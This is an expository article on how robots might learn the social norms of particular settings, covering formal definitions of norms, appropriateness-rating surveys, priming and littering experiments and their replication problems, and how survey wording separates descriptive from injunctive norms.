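# Learning the social norms of particular settings from human reports and surveys

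## What a situational norm is and what a robot must learn

A situational norm is a rule about how to behave in a particular setting, such as keeping one's voice down in a library or waiting one's turn at a counter. People learn many of these rules but seldom write them down. Robots now work in some of these settings. Olson (2025) points out in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that medical robots already deliver medications and lab samples. Psychologists and roboticists have therefore tried to find out which norms apply in which settings, often by asking people, and to put the answers into a form robots can use.

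A robot that assists nurses on a hospital ward should be quiet in a patient's room, but it must answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself when it brings medication. This example comes from *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), by psychologist Bertram Malle's group at Brown University. Taken literally, the instructions conflict, because the robot cannot both keep quiet and answer. A human nurse would hardly notice the conflict, because the patient's question in effect changes the situation.

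### A working definition

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction in a community to do or not do something in a context. Such an instruction is a norm only if enough members demand of each other, to some degree, that they follow it, and only if enough of them actually do. In symbols:

N = (S, C, A, D_f, P)

S is the community. Visitors take their shoes off at the door in one household and keep them on in the house across the street. Such differences can arise between countries, communities or single families, according to *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of robots in simulated homes. One of its simulated weeks follows a family through Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year.

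C is the context. Singing is appropriate at a birthday party but not in a library. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) counts the time of day, the kind of event, the roles of the people present and the agent's own role as part of the context, along with the place. A waiter and a guest in the same restaurant are therefore in different contexts. Some norms apply only to people in certain positions, such as leaders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* also notes.

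A is the action, such as standing in line. The 2019 paper uses "action" broadly, to include mental acts and omissions as well as observable behavior.

D_f is deontic force, meaning how strongly people demand the action or its avoidance ("deontic" is a term from logic for matters of duty and permission). A dinner host may suggest that guests bring a bottle of wine, while an airline requires passengers to fasten their seat belts. The 2020 chapter puts force on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. Everyday English has words for the steps in between, with "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable", which is weaker than "forbidden". Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* found in four studies that people agree on such gradings.

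P is prevalence, the extent to which the community obeys the norm. Many drivers exceed the speed limit on an empty road, so that norm has a lower prevalence than its force would suggest. Force and prevalence usually rise together, but the 2019 paper describes cases where they differ. When a community's norms change, people sometimes still strongly demand that others follow a norm after compliance has begun to fall. Almost everyone may also follow a weakly demanded norm if they benefit enough from conforming.

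Other scholars define norms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which norms depend on expectations. A person prefers to conform on condition that she believes enough others conform (empirical expectations) and believes enough others expect her to (normative expectations). Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues define norms by attitudes rather than conduct. On their account, a group has a norm when a significant proportion of its members hold attitudes that support a principle, and a significant proportion know that the others do.

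The difference between the definitions matters in unusual cases. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone to avoid sharing what they caught. Their evasion makes sense only if a norm of sharing still influenced them, even though they shared little. Brennan's definition fits this case easily, but Malle's fits it less well because it requires that enough people follow the norm.

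Researchers also disagree about whether a norm requires sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public sorting of behavior into permissible and impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. Malle, Bello and Scheutz see no need for sanctions in the definition, because a community might uphold a norm without ever having had to punish anyone. If norms depend on sanctions, a robot should watch for reprimands to learn them, but if they depend on what people demand of each other, the direct way to learn them is to ask.

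### Norms, preferences and values

Taking milk in coffee is common, but coffee drinkers do not require it of one another, so Malle and colleagues class it as a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people both do it and insist that others do it. Brushing teeth in the morning is likewise only a habit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because even if nearly everyone in a town does it, the practice does not depend on anyone expecting others to do the same. A robot that only counted what people do would not distinguish norms from preferences and habits.

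Values are more general than norms. Loyalty and honesty are ideals that a person can realize through many actions in many settings, whereas a norm specifies an action for a context. A robot instructed to "be loyal" would still not know how to respond when a visitor asks for a patient's diagnosis, but the norm "Do not discuss a patient's diagnosis with visitors" covers that case and arguably expresses the same ideal. The distinction is not always clear, since the 2020 chapter also includes quite abstract norms, such as showing respect, that look a good deal like values.

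### Types of norm

A prescription is a norm about what one should do, a permission about what one may do, and a prohibition about what one must not do. A visitor to a hospital room should speak softly, may sit down and must not smoke. (Whether conventional, social, moral and legal norms are also different types is a separate debate, on which Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Norms*, touch.)

In the scheme of Malle and colleagues, each type of norm affects a robot's planning differently. A prescription creates a goal, and its force sets the goal's priority. A permission leaves an existing goal in place. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a prohibited action or consequence. A single prescription is enough to tell a robot what to do, but prohibitions only rule things out, and checking every possible step against all of them could overwhelm the planner. The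 2019 paper therefore proposes to guide the robot mainly by the prescriptions of the setting it is in.

A descriptive norm is what people in a community commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, had a robot break both kinds while it played a scavenger hunt against human participants. It broke a descriptive norm by making a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory, and an injunctive norm by taking a participant's object instead of its own. Malle's definition of a norm requires both that people follow it and that they demand others do so. Putting milk in coffee is common but not demanded, so it is a descriptive norm but not a norm in Malle's sense. Survey designers have to word their questions to account for this difference.

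### What the robot has to do

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that robots in the role of collaborator or social partner need a "norm capacity", the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. At the moment of acting, this comes down to three steps:

1. Identify the context.
2. Retrieve the norms that belong to it.
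3. Weigh those norms against each other and against the task.

Nobody knows exactly how people identify a setting, but Malle and colleagues describe two ways a robot might. It could gather enough cues (a bed, a call button, a person in a gown) to make "patient's room" the most likely label, then activate the whole set of norms linked to that label. Or it could skip the label and let single features trigger single norms, so that someone giving a speech would trigger "be quiet" in any setting. This second method depends on the right features occurring together in the world.

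In 2019 the same researchers thought machines were unable to recognize the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what, in which role and in which space. Models that process images and text together have since come much closer to doing so. Kim and colleagues use such models to control a household robot in simulated homes, based on its camera views, residents' remarks and a weekly list of house rules.

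Retrieval is harder when nobody supplies the rules. *NormAct* (2026), another set of robot tasks, gives the model a first-person view and an ordinary goal but doesn't mention the relevant norm, such as waiting in a queue or washing a used dish. The model has to work out the norm from the scene.

A robot must weigh norms by their force because norms can conflict. It may have to break a moderate prohibition to obey a strong prescription, as a person does who lies to save a life. Suppose, for illustration, that being quiet in a patient's room has a force of 0.4 and answering a patient's question has a force of 0.8. The robot should then speak, because silence would violate the stronger norm. Malle and colleagues avoid this calculation in the hospital case by splitting the context, so that "patient's room" and "patient's room, patient has asked a question" each have their own norms. That works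 only for conflicts someone has foreseen, so the robot must still weigh norms by force in the others.

### Why researchers ask people

To do any of this, a robot needs a stock of norms to retrieve. Malle's group suspects that writing them all down would be too cumbersome for engineers. According to *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), communities class almost every behavior as acceptable or not, and these classes shift quickly and differ from group to group. Many of the rules, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, are also arbitrary, so an engineer cannot work them out from what would be useful or harmless.

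A robot could instead learn norms by watching people, but this method is weakest for prohibitions, because there is usually nothing to see when people comply with one. Nobody on a hospital ward smokes or juggles, so video of the ward can't show which of the two is prohibited.

Prescriptions leave ambiguous traces in behavior. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people at the beach on a warm day eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is guided by a norm. A clever observer could notice that people queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways, and that they queue even though they would rather be served at once. Open disapproval would be the clearest evidence, but it is rare in communities that keep their norms well, and praise for ordinary compliance is even rarer. A robot could provoke reprimands by making mistakes, but that would be undesirable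 around patients.

Recent experiments with language models support this pessimism about learning by watching, at least for machines. Li and colleagues put a model into a simulated café or shop with five to nine other agents, all subject to a hidden, deliberately arbitrary rule. The model could watch the others for 200 steps, and a red X marked any agent that broke the rule. The researchers then tested whether the model could finish a task without breaking the rule itself. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of test episodes in the layout where it had learned. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in finding the rule rather than obeying it.

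The models' stated beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after compliant behavior. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong rule while other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and dropped the rule only after receiving a penalty itself.

It is uncertain how far these numbers carry over to a hospital. The test used arbitrary rules so that models could not rely on what they had already read, which makes it harder than a ward, where much is familiar. But its immediate, visible sanctions make it easier. Human players did far better, with 88.0% for the best performance on each rule, and mostly reported relying on watching others, either alone or combined with learning from their own mistakes. So the ambiguity of ordinary behavior is a bigger obstacle for current models than for people, though invisible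 prohibitions are a problem for both.

Models also mistake habits for norms. Wynn and colleagues had a community of agents enforce one rule, that every message include a certain symbol, while its members also showed a few meaningless quirks. One model summarized the norm as also requiring a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Models kept copying the quirks even when the researchers penalized it.

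A survey avoids much of this. People can say what is forbidden in a place even if nobody there is doing it, and when asked what one is supposed to do, they should leave out mere habits such as putting milk in coffee. But reports can also be wrong. In one study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all the landlords sampled said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. This is one reason it makes sense that Malle and colleagues do not rely on surveys alone. For a nurse-assistant robot, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people concerned, and human teachers would then correct the resulting list of norms.

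## Measuring which behavior fits which place, before robots

Psychologists asked people which behaviors suit which places decades before anyone wanted this information for robots. Most research on social behavior in the early 1970s compared people with one another. A 1974 study compared behaviors and places instead, and researchers still use its method.

### A grid of behaviors and situations

Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral Appropriateness and Situational Constraint as Dimensions of Social Behavior*, had 52 undergraduates rate how appropriate each of 15 behaviors would be in each of 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

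Averaging over the students gives one number per cell. The mean of a row then shows how acceptable a behavior is in general, which Price and Bouffard called behavioral appropriateness. The mean of a column shows how much a situation allows. A low column mean indicates high situational constraint, because people consider few of the behaviors acceptable there. The numbers in this small grid are invented:

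| Invented ratings (0–9) | Library | Restaurant | Park | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Eating | 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Shouting | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Column mean | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Shouting is the least appropriate behavior overall, and the library is the most constrained place. The overall mean is 5, reading is 2 points above it, and the library is 2 points below it, so the means alone predict a rating of 5 for reading in the library. They predict 4 for eating there. The actual ratings are 8 for reading and 1 for eating. These 3-point gaps are the interaction, the part of a rating that is specific to a pairing of behavior and place.

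The squared distances of the nine cells from 5 add up to 102. Differences between behaviors account for 42 of this, differences between situations for 24 and the interaction for 36. A robot that knew only the row and column means would therefore miss about a third of the variation in this grid, and it would rate eating in a library almost as acceptable as reading there.

In the real data, too, behaviors, situations and their interaction each accounted for a substantial share of the variance. Differences between raters mattered less, according to Eriksson and colleagues (2023) in *Appropriateness Ratings of Everyday Behaviors in the United States*. Shouting had a much lower overall rating than eating, and Price and Bouffard concluded that general appropriateness is a property of the behavior itself. To explain this property, Eriksson and colleagues proposed that people judge a behavior inappropriate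 when it has characteristics that their society generally dislikes. If so, a robot could roughly guess how appropriate a behavior is even if nobody has rated it.

Price and Bouffard also tested their two concepts on 42 new participants using different measurement methods, and reported initial support for them. Price's companion paper from the same year, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, used a statistical analysis to group situations whose ratings rose and fell together across behaviors. It found four clusters of situations and four of behaviors, with some behavior clusters appropriate only in certain situation clusters. This suggests that norms learned in one setting may carry over to similar ones.

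The largest recent American version of the grid has 37 behaviors and 15 situations. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, describe how 555 US adults filled it in, each rating 50 of the 555 cells. The interaction is easy to see in the results. Reading scored 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. Each cell had about 40 ratings, and the typical standard error of a cell's mean was 0.32, which implies that individual raters varied around the mean with a standard deviation of about 2 points. So the averages are fairly precise even though people differ quite a bit. (International surveys have since used similar grids, among them *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025).)

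An appropriateness rating is still not a norm in the sense of the working definition above, because high ratings mix prescriptions with permissions, which a robot needs to tell apart. Waving to a friend in one's own room scored 7.72, almost the same as reading in class. A teacher may well require students to read, but nobody has to wave to a friend. Low ratings are more informative, since they usually point to some kind of prohibition.

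### Activities that suit a scene

A grid also contains only the behaviors its designers thought of. In *Categories of Environmental Scenes*, a study of how people sort places into kinds, Tversky and Hemenway (1983) instead asked participants to list activities that were appropriate in various scenes.

Tversky and Hemenway built a taxonomy of scenes and used measures of cognition, behavior and communication to identify its basic level, the level of description that people prefer. With objects, people usually say "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair", and the equivalent for places might be "restaurant" rather than "indoors" or "pizzeria". If a robot is to attach a set of norms to each label, someone has to decide how specific the labels should be, and the basic level is a reasonable place to start.

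Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, interpret the same lists differently. They think the lists also reveal the mental structures that guide people's conduct in a place, because participants were asked for appropriate activities, not common ones, and produced systematic, organized sets for each scene.

This seems right but incomplete, because "appropriate" also covers things that nobody demands, such as eating ice cream at the beach. The lists probably mix permissions and prescriptions, with no record of which is which. They contain no prohibitions, because nobody was asked to list inappropriate activities.

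### The library experiments

Ratings and lists show what people know when asked. *The Silence of the Library* (Aarts and Dijksterhuis, 2003) tested whether a place can bring its norm to mind, and even change behavior, without a conscious decision.

The researchers began by checking that silence in libraries is a norm. On 10-point scales, 66 students gave an average of 9.02 for how much people important to them thought they should be silent there (the injunctive norm), 8.06 for how silent most other people are (the descriptive norm), and 7.72 for their own silence. When they analyzed all the measures together, only the injunctive norm predicted how silent students said they were. A second sample of 62 students showed the same pattern for good manners in exclusive restaurants, but there the two norms correlated so strongly (0.73) that their effects are hard to separate.

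The first experiment had 50 students in three groups. One group looked at a picture of a library for 30 seconds and expected to visit it afterwards. Another saw the same picture but expected no visit. The third saw a railway platform and expected to go there. Neither picture showed people.

The students then saw strings of letters and decided as fast as they could whether each was a real word. Four of the words related to silence (in English, "silent", "quiet", "still" and "whisper"). Psychologists take faster recognition as a sign that the idea behind a word is already active in the mind.

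The second experiment repeated the three conditions with 69 other students, who read ten words aloud into a headset microphone. They believed they were helping to design communication systems, while the researchers measured how loudly they spoke.

| Group | Silence words (ms) | Other words (ms) | Loudness of speech (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, expected a visit | 524 | 553 | 83.16 |
| Library, no visit | 568 | 566 | 84.62 |
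| Railway station, expected a visit | 578 | 562 | 84.48 |

Students who expected to go to the library recognized the silence words 44 to 54 milliseconds faster than the other groups. They also spoke 1.3 to 1.5 decibels more softly. This small difference is not far above the smallest a listener can notice and is less than half the 3.2-decibel gap between the men and women in the experiment. Mood and arousal didn't explain it.

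As Aarts and Dijksterhuis had predicted, the picture alone had no reliable effect on either measure. On their account, the norm becomes active only when a person means to enter the library, because someone walking past it to the cafeteria has no reason to lower their voice.

The third experiment used an exclusive restaurant. The researchers first flashed pictures of places for 400 milliseconds and timed how quickly people judged whether a word such as "well-mannered" described how one should behave there. A month later, 42 of these people came back. Each looked at a picture of either the restaurant or the railway station, expecting to visit it, and then ate a crumbly biscuit in front of a hidden camera. Those who had seen the restaurant cleared crumbs from the table 1.79 times on average, against 0.60 times for the others. In the restaurant group, people who had answered faster a month earlier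 tidied more (a correlation of −0.65 between response time and tidying). This experiment had no group that saw the restaurant without expecting a visit, so the evidence for that condition comes only from the library.

How often people had recently visited such places made no difference in the second or third experiment. The researchers concluded that people can learn a setting's norms without much direct experience of it. If so, survey respondents could report on places they seldom go. But the samples were small, so finding no effect is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter.

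### Replications and criticism

These experiments are examples of what psychologists call social priming, in which a passing cue is supposed to change what people do. Such studies have replicated poorly. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications, which repeat the original method as exactly as possible. Of the 18 that included one of the original researchers, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations.

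If the groups were equal in size, the loudness effect in the library study was roughly 0.7 standard deviations. This is very close to the average for the original studies in the review (0.72), so its size is no reason to treat it as an exception. An experiment with about 23 people per group would fail to detect a true effect that large about a third of the time.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues concluded that priming effects on behavior are real and survive corrections for bias. Other defenders of priming argue that the effects depend on subtle features of the context, or that skeptics picked the most fragile findings to repeat. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that corrections can't fully repair a biased literature, and that if the effects were real, all 52 independent attempts to repeat them would have had to run into some hidden obstacle. They also cite an exchange between Dijksterhuis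 and the critic Ulrich Schimmack that suggests a simpler explanation, namely that original researchers often left out results when the predicted effect did not appear.

Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* reported that nine experiments failed to replicate another well-known finding by Dijksterhuis, that thinking about professors improves scores on a knowledge test.

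A close independent replication of the library experiments is hard to find, and the two studies that look most like confirmations don't help much. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) reported that the library effect depended on how strongly a person tends to conform. But two of its three researchers also did the original research, and there is reason to be careful with findings that an effect depends on some other factor. *Elderly Priming* (2026), on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, reviews experiments in which words about old age supposedly made people walk more slowly. It argues that researchers published studies that had not reproduced the effect as discoveries about when it occurs.

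The other study, *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008), reported that places activate their norms when people expect to visit them and when the scene contains traces of others, such as a glass of wine on a table. It deserves no weight, because an official inquiry found that Diederik Stapel had committed fraud in 55 publications (Univers, *Levelt*, 2012), and Wikiwand's *Diederik Stapel* lists this paper among those retracted.

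The word-recognition result is somewhat more credible than the results for loudness and crumbs. Psychologists broadly accept that one idea can help people recognize a related word faster, as "nurse" does for "doctor", and Mac Giolla and colleagues left studies of that kind out of their review. But this kind of priming should also have helped the students who saw the library without expecting a visit, and they were only 10 milliseconds faster than the railway group. The result comes from a single experiment with about 17 people per group.

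Overall, the experiments are weak evidence that a place brings its norms to mind automatically, and very weak evidence that it changes behavior without people noticing. This matters little for robot designers, who need to know which norms people attach to a place. The surveys provide that information and don't depend on priming.

### What remained unmeasured

By 2003 nobody in this line of work had asked people to name the norms of a place and counted the answers. Aarts and Dijksterhuis chose silence and good manners in advance, so their data can't show whether people would also have named other library norms, such as returning books on time or not eating near the shelves. The grid also can't show which other norms people would have named.

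These studies also measured agreement only in part. Low variance between raters means that people give similar scores to behaviors they are shown, but it doesn't measure how many would name a given norm unprompted. All participants in the restaurant experiment accepted all four words for good manners, but the researchers had picked an easy case.

The only study that directly timed judgments about how one should behave analyzed just those four words and one restaurant. It did not compare different settings, nor did it compare prescriptions with prohibitions. Malle and colleagues later compared prescriptions with prohibitions using timed yes-or-no judgments.

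## Asking what people do or what they approve of

A survey can ask what people do in a place (the descriptive norm) or what they approve of there (the injunctive norm). The answers are often similar, as they were in the restaurant study by Aarts and Dijksterhuis. To find out whether the two norms affect behavior separately, researchers needed a case where they conflict. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, used litter, which most people disapprove of but which is common in many places.

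### The littering experiments

In the first experiment, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a large handbill under the windshield wiper. There were no trash cans, so they could only take the handbill with them or drop it. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. On the way to the car, each visitor met a person who worked for the researchers. Half the time this person dropped a handbill, which drew the visitor's attention to the floor. The other half of the time the person just walked past.

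The fourth experiment repeated the littered conditions with 127 visitors, but for some of them the researchers swept the litter into three large piles. They got the idea during the first experiment, when the wind blew the litter against a wall in a neat line and almost nobody littered. The table gives the share of visitors who dropped their handbill.

| Floor of the garage | Person walked past | Person dropped a handbill |
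|---|---|---|
| Clean (experiment 1) | 14% | 6% |
| Littered (experiment 1) | 32% | 54% |
| Littered, not swept (experiment 4) | 33% | 45% |
| Littered, swept into piles (experiment 4) | 29% | 18% |

People littered more where others had littered, especially when something drew their attention to the floor. This is a descriptive norm effect. The swept garage held just as much litter, but the piles were a sign that someone disapproved of littering. When a dropped handbill drew attention to the floor, 18% littered in the swept garage, compared with 45% in the unswept one. A robot that measured only the amount of litter would have treated the two garages as the same.

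In the fifth experiment, Cialdini and colleagues put handbills with different messages on 259 cars outside a public library, without using the dropped handbill or the arranged litter. Drivers littered 10% of the handbills that asked them not to litter and 25% of those that invited them to visit an art museum. Between these two, littering rates rose from the message about recycling to those about switching off lights and voting, matching students' earlier ratings of how closely each norm was related to not littering.

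The evidence for some of the smaller effects is weaker. The drop from 14% to 6% in the clean garage was not statistically significant by itself, although a later experiment in a dormitory mailroom supported it. There, 10.7% of residents littered a clean floor, but only 3.6% did when a single piece of watermelon rind lay on it. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from an open-science teaching project, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the surroundings still affected littering, but a single piece of litter could lead people to litter.

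Cialdini and colleagues also couldn't check what people were thinking about. Someone who drops paper beside neatly swept piles looks especially rude, and visitors may have kept their handbills to avoid resembling that person. The fifth experiment avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that a reminder of what people disapprove of can change behavior by itself.

### Two kinds of expectation

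In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri imagines a country where many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet bribes are common and tolerated. To predict whether someone there will pay a bribe, one has to know what they think other people do and expect, as well as whether they think bribery is wrong.

In her definition, a person's preference for following a rule depends on these beliefs, the empirical and normative expectations. Some people prefer to follow it only if they also believe that others might reward or punish them. A rule is a social norm if enough people know of it and would prefer to follow it under these conditions. The community follows the norm if enough of these people also believe that the conditions hold. So a library could have a norm against phone calls even when most visitors ignore it because they no longer believe that others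 comply.

A survey can identify social norms in Bicchieri's sense by asking visitors who now leave the room to take a call whether they would still do so if everyone else took calls at their tables. Those who say no are following a social norm, while those who say yes have a moral conviction or a personal habit.

The word "expect" is ambiguous, because "people expect me to be quiet" can describe a prediction based on how I have behaved before, or a demand. Bicchieri's definition of normative expectations allows for both readings. A survey meant to measure the demand should therefore ask what others think one *should* do.

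According to Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, the popular "knowledge, attitudes and practices" surveys typically record what people know, what they personally think is right and what they do, but not what they expect of one another.

### Four questions about one phone call

*Nurses' Attitudes and Clinical Judgment on Skin Disinfection Before Subcutaneous Injection*, a recent survey based on Bicchieri's questions, shows how to word the missing items. Nurses rated their agreement with separate statements that one should always disinfect the skin, that most nurses around them think so, that most nurses around them do it, and that their colleagues would probably notice and reprimand them if they skipped it.

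The same approach works for phone calls in a library. The answers below are invented, and come from 100 imaginary regular visitors.

| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Do you take phone calls at your table here? | 20 say yes |
| Out of 100 visitors, how many take calls at their table? | Average guess: 45 |
| Do you think it is wrong to take calls at a table here? | 85 say yes |
| Out of 100 visitors, how many think it is wrong? | Average guess: 60 |

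Suppose a robot in this library can relay calls to visitors aloud, and its designers have to decide whether it should do so at the reading tables.

People's reports of their own behavior give the robot a rough estimate of how common calls are. It would learn that a person talking on the phone is no cause for alarm. But it should not infer a prohibition from the 80 who take no calls, since some of them may have no signal or never get calls. People may also underreport behavior that embarrasses them.

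The guesses about what most people do are empirical expectations, from which the robot can learn what visitors are used to. In this example the guesses are more than twice the reported rate. That could easily happen, because people hear someone talking on the phone but don't notice those who let their phones ring silently. The robot would be wrong to take 45 as the true frequency, and also wrong to treat frequency as permission.

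Respondents' personal views of what is right are the most direct evidence of what the community approves of, and here they are clearly against calls. These views can mislead in a different way, because a person may think a call is wrong without demanding that others refrain. They also miss norms that people privately reject but still enforce (discussed in a later section), and a robot that broke one of those norms would get into trouble.

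The guesses about most people's opinions are normative expectations. They help predict reactions, because a visitor who believes others don't mind calls is probably less likely to complain about one. But everyone's guess can be wrong in the same direction, as with the landlords who underestimated one another's tolerance. In this library, a robot that used only these guesses would underestimate disapproval by 25 percentage points.

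If a designer could ask only two of these questions, the two about what is right would be the best choice. When their answers differ, it seems safest for the robot to avoid anything judged wrong in either answer, at least until someone corrects it. The questions about behavior are useful for the prevalence part of a norm (P in the definition by Malle and colleagues), but they can't replace the questions about approval.

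### Paying people to predict each other's answers

People asked what others approve of have little reason to think hard about it, and some will just give their own opinion. Krupka and Weber (2013) address this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* by paying respondents whose answers match the most common one.

Respondents read about a situation and a list of things a person could do in it. They rate each action as "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate". The researchers then draw one action at random and pay a bonus to everyone whose rating of it matches the most common one in the session. In the original study, the 199 participants received $7 for coming, and the bonus was $5 or $10 depending on the location.

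Suppose 20 people rate how appropriate it is to take a phone call at a library table, with a $5 bonus for choosing the most common rating. Eleven choose "very inappropriate", six "somewhat inappropriate" and three "somewhat appropriate". If this action is drawn for payment, the eleven receive $12 each and the other nine receive $7 each.

Now take a respondent who personally finds calls somewhat appropriate. She thinks there is a 60% chance that "very inappropriate" will be the most common rating, a 30% chance that it will be "somewhat inappropriate" and a 10% chance that it will match her own view. Her expected bonus if the draw falls on this action is then:

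- "Very inappropriate": 0.6 × $5 = $3.00
- "Somewhat inappropriate": 0.3 × $5 = $1.50
- "Somewhat appropriate": 0.1 × $5 = $0.50

Giving her own opinion would cost her $2.50 on average, so she earns more by reporting what she thinks the others will say. The method is therefore a paid version of asking what most people think is right.

Krupka and Weber score the action by converting the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and taking the mean, which here is (11 × −1 + 6 × −1/3 + 3 × 1/3) / 20 = −0.6. They left out a neutral option because people might have picked it only as an obvious meeting point. Respondents could still, in principle, coordinate on something other than the norm.

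The study used the method on a decision about money. In one version, a person has $10 and can give some of it to a stranger who has nothing. In the other, both have $5, and the person can give money or take it. In both versions, the person can end up with $8 and the stranger with $2. Raters scored this outcome at −0.44 when it meant giving $2 and −0.67 when it meant taking $3, so the norm applied to the action as well as the result. A robot would need to make the same distinction, because moving a patient's glasses out of reach is worse than not fetching them, even though the glasses end up in the same place.

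Krupka and Weber then had 106 other people make the decision with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% of people split the money equally in the giving version and 37% did in the taking version. Krupka and Weber had predicted this difference from the ratings, which shows that the answers help predict conduct and are not just polite talk.

However, a robot that stored only the average rating could miss disagreement. Giving the stranger all $10 had a mean score of 0.18, which suggests mild approval, but 43% of people rated it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate.

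Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* that the norms people reported were stable whether they were the giver, the receiver or an uninvolved third party. If this holds in hospitals, visitors and nurses might give similar answers about the same action, but sharing money in a game is very different from acting in a hospital ward. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) asked about tipping and punctuality, and had respondents try to match the answers of either someone from their own university or someone defined by place of birth. This lets a researcher specify the community whose norm the answers should describe.

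### What people conclude from what is common

If people who learn that a behavior is common also come to see it as right, a robot might be able to count how often people do it instead of asking whether they approve. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) tested how far people make this inference.

In five experiments, about 2,300 online participants read short scenes about behaviors such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. They rated each behavior on scales from 0 to 100. After a filler task, they read the scenes again, this time told that either 20% or 80% of the people there were doing it, and gave new ratings. The table shows the average change in ratings, measured in standard deviations.

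| Rating | After learning that 80% do it | After learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Other people think it is moral | +0.47 | −0.11 |
| I think it is moral | +0.007 | −0.08 |
| I would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behavior was common greatly changed what participants thought others approved of, but hardly changed their own view of what is right. Participants thought others approved more even of harmful acts, such as stealing a lunch, after learning that most people did them.

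Participants who read "16 of 20 people" barely changed their own moral judgments, which they gave on the same kind of scale. This suggests that they did not simply move their other answers toward 80. The 20% figure may have had a weaker effect because the combined analysis covered only behaviors that people viewed negatively, and people already know that few others cheat or steal.

It is reasonable to infer that common behavior is approved of, since most things that most people do are fine. But the participants also had their own moral views, which the frequencies barely changed. A robot that learns only from frequencies has no such views to check what it learns against. If 80% of the staff on a busy ward skipped the hand sanitizer, the robot would learn that skipping it is acceptable, even though many of the same staff would say it is wrong. If the robot then skipped it too, the lapse would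 look even more common to anyone watching, including other robots.

Designers should store frequency and approval as separate facts about a norm and ask people directly about approval. Where no answers exist, the robot can still use frequency as a tentative first guess.

### What "supposed to", "allowed" and "appropriate" measure

Even a question about approval can mean different things depending on the verb. The table lists some common wordings in survey questions about a place, with the most plausible reading of each and what else people may have in mind.

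| Wording | Most plausible reading | What else it may pick up |
|---|---|---|
| "What are you supposed to do here?" | Injunctive norm, mainly prescriptions | The purpose of the place, such as reading in a library |
| "What are you allowed to do here?" | Injunctive norm, permissions | Official rules that few people care about |
| "What are you not allowed to do here?" | Injunctive norm, prohibitions | Posted rules more than unwritten ones |
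| "How appropriate is this here?" | Injunctive norm, as a matter of degree | What is usual or fitting |
| "Should you do this here?" | Injunctive norm, or the respondent's own view | Practical advice |
| "What do most people do here?" | Descriptive norm | Guesses based on conspicuous cases |

"Supposed to" has the advantage of referring to a demand from outside the respondent, which makes it closer to a normative expectation than to a personal opinion. "Should" is less clear. Bicchieri notes that an "ought" can express mere prudence, as in the claim that people ought to drive on the right side of the road because they could otherwise get killed. Similarly, a respondent to a survey about libraries could answer "you should bring a sweater" and mean it as practical advice.

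A behavior can be allowed without being approved of. A library may allow phone calls in its lobby even though most people there find them annoying, so a robot that treated permission as approval would annoy them too.

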